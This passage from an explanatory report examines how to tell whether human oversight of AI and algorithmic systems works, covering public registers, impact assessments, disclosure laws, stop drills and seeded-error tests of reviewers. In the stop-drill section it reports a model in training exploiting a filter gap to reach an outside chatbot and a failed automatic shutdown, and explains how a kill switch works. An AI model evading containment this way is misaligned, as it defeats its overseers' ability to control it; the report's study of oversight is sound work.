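A register avoids some of these problems because it covers public bodies, which a government can order to disclose what they use. The Netherlands set up a national Algorithm Register after the childcare benefits scandal. It is broader in some ways than the European Union's planned database of high-risk AI. The EU database concentrates on products companies supply, while the Dutch data protection authority wants registers to show which algorithms an organisation uses, according to Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland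 moet beter*.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) showed that the register was still far from complete. The court asked 70 organisations for lists of their AI systems and interviewed 11 of them in depth, according to a presentation published by eu-LISA (2024). The organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the register.

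That percentage makes the register look somewhat worse than it was. Not every system has to be registered, and 167 of the 433 were experiments. *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that 120 were in regular use. Even if all the registered systems were among those 120, the register would have covered only about a fifth of them.

The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the 433 systems. The court also warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. A register cannot correct this if officials leave out the systems they have classified too low. The court could see what the register left out because it had the power to demand lists from the organisations.

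Britain's register has grown slowly too. The government told its departments in early 2024 that they must publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for recording what a tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had appeared by that January. Without a separate count of the tools in use, nobody can say what share of them had records.

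New York City has a similar difficulty with the tools its own agencies use. Agencies must report certain algorithmic tools every year, and the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *LL35 Report 2025* (2026) lists a record number. Agencies may be reporting more honestly, or they may be using more AI. Five months later, in August 2026, the Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies decide for themselves what to report, and some of the city's risk assessments are voluntary.

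The city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations the Comptroller made in 2023. It had written definitions, set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risk. It had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive. The unfinished items would affect whether an agency could use a particular tool, unlike the finished ones, which are mostly arrangements for governing AI. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to assess the city's tools and take complaints from the public. It was due by June 2026, but by September the city had announced only that the budget included six posts for it.

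### Assessments that agencies complete themselves

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an unusually clear attempt to tie the assessment of a system to what a department must do about it. Under a federal directive on automated decisions, a department answers a long questionnaire about a planned system, including who will be affected, how easily the harm could be reversed and what safeguards exist. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. Decisions may be fully automated at the two lowest levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two highest.

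The assessment score determines what the department has to do. This gives the department a reason to answer optimistically, since a slightly lower score can spare it an expensive safeguard. The department has to publish the result, so outsiders can at least challenge the answers. But the directive's main safeguard for serious decisions is the human reviewer, and the questionnaire does not test whether that reviewer can catch the system's mistakes.

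The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, has a stronger sanction. It gave American federal agencies a year to put in place the safeguards for "high-impact" AI, such as testing before launch. An agency that cannot apply them to a system must stop using it, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

As written, this is the only one of these national or city rules that makes stopping the system the normal result of failure. Its effect depends heavily on which systems an agency calls high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had left out chat tools that its clinicians were using to write medical notes. The waiver is another weakness, because the memorandum makes the chief AI officers who can excuse a system from the safeguards responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, which gives them a professional interest in the system's success.

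### What disclosure has changed

Some employers seem to have stopped using hiring tools because of Local Law 144. One told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to for jobs in New York City. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that an employment lawyer, Michael Schulman, said clients had done without AI they previously used. These are only a few accounts, but they are direct evidence that the law changed what some companies deployed.

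It is much less certain that applicants benefited. The employers apparently wanted to avoid the audit, and there is no sign that their tools had failed one. Recruiters who work without software may discriminate more, and the law does not require anyone to calculate impact ratios for them. Some of Schulman's clients had hoped AI would help them find candidates outside their usual networks.

Public auditors can examine algorithms in more detail than registers provide. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements. It also found that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). An organisation can correct this fault, and an auditor can later check whether it has. One of the nine algorithms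 was CAS, which the Dutch police used to predict where crimes would happen. NL Times reported that the police decided to drop it in February 2026, but this was almost four years after the audit, so other reasons may have mattered more.

The best defence of disclosure is that it can give outsiders enough information to act, even if the organisation itself is unpersuaded. In 2020, the Home Office stopped using a tool that graded visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged it in court. Britain had no register then, and the campaigners had to learn about the tool before they could challenge it. A good register would make such tools easier to find.

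Under Local Law 144, a few employers posted their audits, and researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union collected them. The department used the researchers' lists to choose companies to review, the Comptroller repeated that review, and the department then promised to improve its enforcement methods. None of this would have been possible if employers had filed their audits confidentially. That promise is the documented result so far, and no hiring tool is known to have changed because of the audits or the reviews.

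Outsiders also need time and skill. Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours finding the New York audits and extracting their contents, far more than a rejected applicant could spare. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that councils, auditors, ombudsmen and the media had limited capacity to check AI in Dutch local government. Council members doubted that they knew enough about it, and only a few local audit offices had researched it.

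Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public archive, identify the version of the tool and leave old results available. Some employers replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Of the 25 audit reports the researchers found from 2023, only 13 were followed by one in 2024. In the other 12 cases, the employer or vendor may have dropped the tool, decided the law did not apply, or simply stopped publishing. Even where both years' reports exist, they often do not show whether the tool had changed. An archive would be cheap, and it would let researchers see whether employers fix or abandon their tools after a bad result.

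## How can one tell whether oversight works?

The researchers who collected New York's hiring audits could see only what employers had chosen to publish. An employee, an internal auditor or a regulator can usually see more. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls on organisations to run "explicit tests of reviewing power" instead of simply stating that a human is in the loop. It is a perspective paper and does not try out the tests, but other industries have used several of them for years. The tests that take little effort can show that oversight is failing, but not that it works. Showing that it works requires someone to recheck real decisions, switch the system off or plant mistakes in it.

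### What the documents and the staff reveal

Reading a committee's charter takes ten minutes and is most useful for finding what is missing. If no document names a person who may stop the system without asking anyone else, and a deputy for nights and holidays, then probably nobody can stop it at two in the morning. A complete charter is much weaker evidence that oversight works, since TD Bank's oversight failed even though its arrangements looked adequate on paper.

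Interviews can reveal more if the auditor asks the people who oversee the system about a particular event, such as the last time it was wrong, how they found out and what they did about it. Someone who has dealt with a failure usually remembers awkward details, such as who objected, and the auditor can check these against emails and logs. If an overseer cannname no error after a year, the system may be very reliable, but the overseer should still be able to explain how an error would be detected.

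Good talkers do better in interviews, and some answers are untrue, such as the assurance about testing that TD Bank's committee received. It helps to ask a reviewer and the reviewer's manager the same question separately, and then ask for the test results.

### What the organisation has done before

A list of the systems an organisation has refused, changed or withdrawn is better evidence, because each entry should have left traces elsewhere. If a committee withdrew a model in March, the model's log should end in March. The list can still mislead, because some changes loosen the controls, as JPMorgan's new risk model did. An auditor should therefore find out who asked for each change. The auditor should also look for complaints that led to no action, since the organisation is unlikely to have listed them.

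The same records show how long the organisation took to act on a warning. The University of Michigan's hospitals turned off their sepsis alerts less than a month after the surge began. Australia's employment department took ten months to pause its unlawful cancellations, and Robodebt continued for more than two and a half years after a tribunal member explained why it was unlawful. An auditor can estimate the harm caused by delay. The invented hospital's score misses 14 patients on beta-blockers a month, so if a warning waits ten weeks for a committee meeting, the score misses about 32 more.

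Measured response time depends on when counting starts. An organisation may count from the day it formally recognised the problem, while an auditor should look for the first email that mentioned it. The measure also covers only reported faults, so an organisation that discourages complaints may have a short response time.

One simple check is to divide reviewers' working hours by their caseload, as with Cigna's doctors. Suppose an agency has five reviewers who each work six hours a day and together handle 3,600 cases a day. They have 30 seconds for each case. If reading a file takes four minutes, they can read at most 450 files a day, or one in eight. Unless they know which files to choose, even diligent reviewers will catch at most about an eighth of the errors that only a full reading would reveal.

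Spending too little time on reviews is strong evidence that oversight is failing, but spending enough time is only weak evidence that it works. A file can be open on the screen without anyone reading it, and in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people were no more accurate than the AI they were checking even after 20 minutes of research. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a minimum time for reviewing safety-critical decisions. An auditor should look at the spread of times as well as the average, because a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide thousands of very short ones.

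### Checking the decisions again

All the tests so far examine the conditions for good review, while an independent re-check examines the decisions themselves. Experts decide a random sample of finished cases again, without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's answer. The sample should include cases in which nobody complained, as it did when the US health department's inspector general sampled insurers' refusals. The New York State Comptroller made similar checks by re-examining hiring audits and placing test calls to New York City's helpline.

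A re-check uses real errors, so nobody has to guess what a realistic one looks like. But if errors are rare, a sample may contain too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Suppose 140 errors remain among roughly 9,900 approved decisions. A sample of 500 would contain about seven of them, so the auditor could conclude only that between about 70 and 280 errors remain in every 10,000 approvals. The experts may also make the same mistake as the first reviewer if they have the same incomplete file, much as Cigna's second doctor did with the vitamin D test.

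### Switching the system off

In a stop drill, someone with the authority to halt the system does so on an ordinary working day, and someone else times it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a statement from November 2026, gives an unusually precise figure for how fast the company can stop its own models. It describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

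*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how this works. Each research job has an identity number, which it sends with every request to a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or an automatic monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because OpenAI temporarily stores recent permissions to handle the large number of requests. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop answering research jobs.

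The 35-second figure is good evidence that OpenAI can stop a run quickly once the order arrives. It covers the company's research systems, not the products it sells, and it leaves out the time before the order, which accounted for most of the delay in a September 2026 incident. A model in training had found a gap in the filters that kept it off the internet and had used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that there was also confusion about whether to stop the run.

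Control Room should help with the mechanical part of such a failure, because a monitor can now send the stop order itself, but it cannot help people who are unsure whether to give the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop. The job's other software may also keep running after the model stops responding to it, and a message already sent outside the organisation cannot be recalled.

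A more demanding drill would time the response from a simulated warning to the night shift, because a drill on a quiet afternoon, with the one person who knows the procedure on duty, would give a flattering result. It would also test what replaces the system. OpenAI can leave an experiment idle, but a ward that loses its risk score still has to decide which patients to check every hour. If the invented hospital's score disappeared from the screens within a minute but the nurses were working from a list printed at seven in the morning, they would keep using the score until evening, and the hospital might learn this only from a drill. No drill shows whether anyone would have noticed that the system needed stopping.

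### Guns that are not in the bag

In a seeded-error test, someone places cases with known mistakes in a reviewer's workload and counts how many the reviewer catches. Airports have used a version of this test for years because the bombs and guns that screeners look for in X-ray images almost never appear.

The airport version is called threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's real bag, and the screener has to spot it. The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of planted threats they detect, and gives them frequent feedback. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The average was 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage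 Screening?*

That figure is reassuring only if the planted weapons look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from the airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were not plausibly hidden, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images in which the software had placed a weapon among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with a bag.

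A screener who learns to recognise fakes can therefore get a high score and still miss a real gun. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, because two thirds of the images looked realistic. The raters also had an hour's introduction to the possible flaws and no queue of passengers, so they probably noticed more flaws than they would at work. Even so, a hit rate can't be trusted without knowing how hard the test was, because hit rates for the same job can vary enormously. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites baggage screeners' miss rates as high as 95%.

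### Why people miss rare errors

Planted errors also have to be rare, because people search differently when they expect to find nothing. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the original laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in only 1%.

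Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this on experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine screening at an American hospital. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

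The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the results, since the radiologists believed the clinic's patients were real. Evans and colleagues think the cause is mostly a change in standards. When cancer is rare, people need more evidence before they report it, and they stop searching sooner. A test in which half the cases are wrong will therefore overstate how well reviewers perform at screening.

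This research concerns visual searches, and people who read an AI's written summaries may behave differently. But a similar effect seems likely, because someone reviewing a reliable system also rarely finds anything.

Planted errors are more useful for measuring how alert reviewers are than for keeping them alert, because the evidence that planting more of them helps is weak. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to stop people missing rare targets. Only one worked, interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

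### Planting an error without harming anyone

A hospital must never give a real patient a false score to test whether the doctor notices, because the doctor may miss it. Evans and colleagues used old scans with known outcomes and gave them fictitious names, identity numbers and dates of birth, keeping only the true birth year. They kept the cases out of official reports, and told a radiologist that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal result. The hospital's ethics board approved the study and all the radiologists agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case.

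An insurer could do the same with closed claims. It would choose treatments that independent doctors agree were necessary, disguise the patients' identities and mark the claims the way the software marks those it recommends refusing. Somebody outside the reviewing team would keep a list of the planted cases. The computer system would block any resulting letter or payment, whatever the medical director decided. The insurer would also have to delete the cases from its statistics and from any data it uses to retrain the software, because the planted mistakes could otherwise distort the figures or lead the software to make similar mistakes on real claims.

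The test also needs some correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Evans and colleagues likewise included healthy women. Reviewing forty cases at four minutes each would take less than three hours, though preparing them would take longer.

The method suits work that people do from files or images. On a ward, a doctor who went to see a made-up patient would find no one there and immediately realise it was a test. The invented hospital would have to use written cases in a training session, which would be less realistic, and the doctors would know they were being tested.

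### What 12 out of 40 means

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors. Their detection rate is 30%, but 40 errors is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests.

If the system is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases, it makes 200 errors. At a detection rate of 30%, the reviewers catch 60 and miss about 140. Given the interval, the number missed could be anywhere from about 110 to 164. Even at the low end, the reviewers miss more than half of the errors, so the organisation does not need a larger test before it acts.

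If reviewers catch none of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably below 10%, because at a rate of 10% they would have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of missing all 30. In general, when reviewers catch none, dividing three by the number of planted errors gives an approximate upper limit on their catch rate at 95% confidence.

Small tests are poor at measuring improvement. If the organisation trains its reviewers and they then catch 20 of 40 planted errors, the rise from 30% to 50% could still be due to chance. To measure a catch rate of about 30% to within five percentage points, it would need roughly 320 planted errors. Small tests are even worse for ranking people. If eight reviewers get five errors each, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 30% has about a one in six chance of missing all five. Punishing that person would be unfair and would teach the others to look for planted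 errors.

Reviewers must also avoid overturning correct outputs. In this example they fix 60 errors, so they do more good than harm only if they overturn fewer than 60 of the 9,800 correct outputs, or about 0.6%. A test would need around 500 planted correct cases to establish such a low rate. Re-checking the overrides that reviewers have made is easier.

These calculations treat the planted errors as typical of the real ones. They also treat all errors as equally serious, so an organisation should report dangerous errors separately. A seeded test covers only the mistakes somebody thought to plant. The invented hospital would learn about its beta-blocker problem this way only if someone like the cardiologist helped write the cases. Because the computer intercepts a planted case as soon as the reviewer decides, the test also cannot show whether a manager would later have reversed the override.

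### What the law counts as meaningful

A related question in European law is whether a person has really taken part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts "solely" automated decisions but does not define how much human involvement is enough to escape the restriction. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

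In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much a credit score influenced a lender's decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A company can therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human makes the final decision.

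That year, the Amsterdam appeal court was not satisfied with Uber's assurance that staff had reviewed its decisions to remove drivers accused of fraud. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge those staff had, and the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act also relaxed the restriction on most solely automated decisions that do not use sensitive data. Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI, reviewers should play an active part, weigh the recommendation against other factors and be able to go against it. The guidance that the Dutch regulator opened to consultation in 2025 focuses more on working conditions, such as time pressure and screen design.

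Together, these tests cover information, competence, authority and, in part, time. They cover independence less fully, and none sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. An organisation could meet most of them on paper with a good job description. Evidence that its reviewers had caught 32 of 40 planted errors would be much more persuasive to a court. If they had caught only two, the organisation would know that they were not providing the oversight the job description claimed.

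### Good systems, good actors and new rituals

Kasneci and Kasneci note that unchanged approvals can reflect either a strong model or ceremonial review. This is a sound objection to judging oversight by the number of overrides, but not to testing reviewers with seeded errors, because the organisation plants those errors itself. If the system is so accurate that even poor reviewers leave few errors behind, the organisation could reasonably spend less on individual review and more on monitoring for drift.

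Staff may also try harder when they expect a test. In fairness, an organisation should tell them that tests take place, but not when. The results may still overstate how well staff normally perform, as airport hit rates may. But bad results are then more convincing, because staff missed the errors even when they were trying harder in case of a test.

Keeping the test from becoming a formality is harder. Once managers have a target for catching planted errors, they have a reason to make the errors easy, and the same 40 cases may be reused every year until everyone knows them. An organisation can reduce this risk by having outsiders choose the cases and by drawing them from recently discovered errors. It can also decide in advance how it will respond to a bad score, such as by lowering caseloads or narrowing the system's use. Managers who want a good score can still get around these measures,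 but an auditor can at least ask what changed after the last bad result and treat a record with no bad results as suspicious.

### Signs of procedure and signs of control

| | Procedure alone | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The committee "reviews" and "advises" | A named person can stop the system, day or night |
| Last failure | Nobody can describe one, or say how it would come to light | Staff describe it, and the logs agree |
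| Past decisions | A list of approvals | Refusals and withdrawals, with reasons and dates |
| Warnings | They wait for the next meeting | Someone acts before much more harm occurs |
| Workload | Seconds for a file that takes minutes to read | Enough time, or a good rule for choosing which files to read |
| Finished cases | Staff re-check only those that people appeal | Independent experts re-check a random sample |
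| Stopping | A policy says it is possible | Staff have done it, and knew what to use instead |
| Planted errors | Never tried, or easy to recognise | Realistic and rare, and a bad result changes something |
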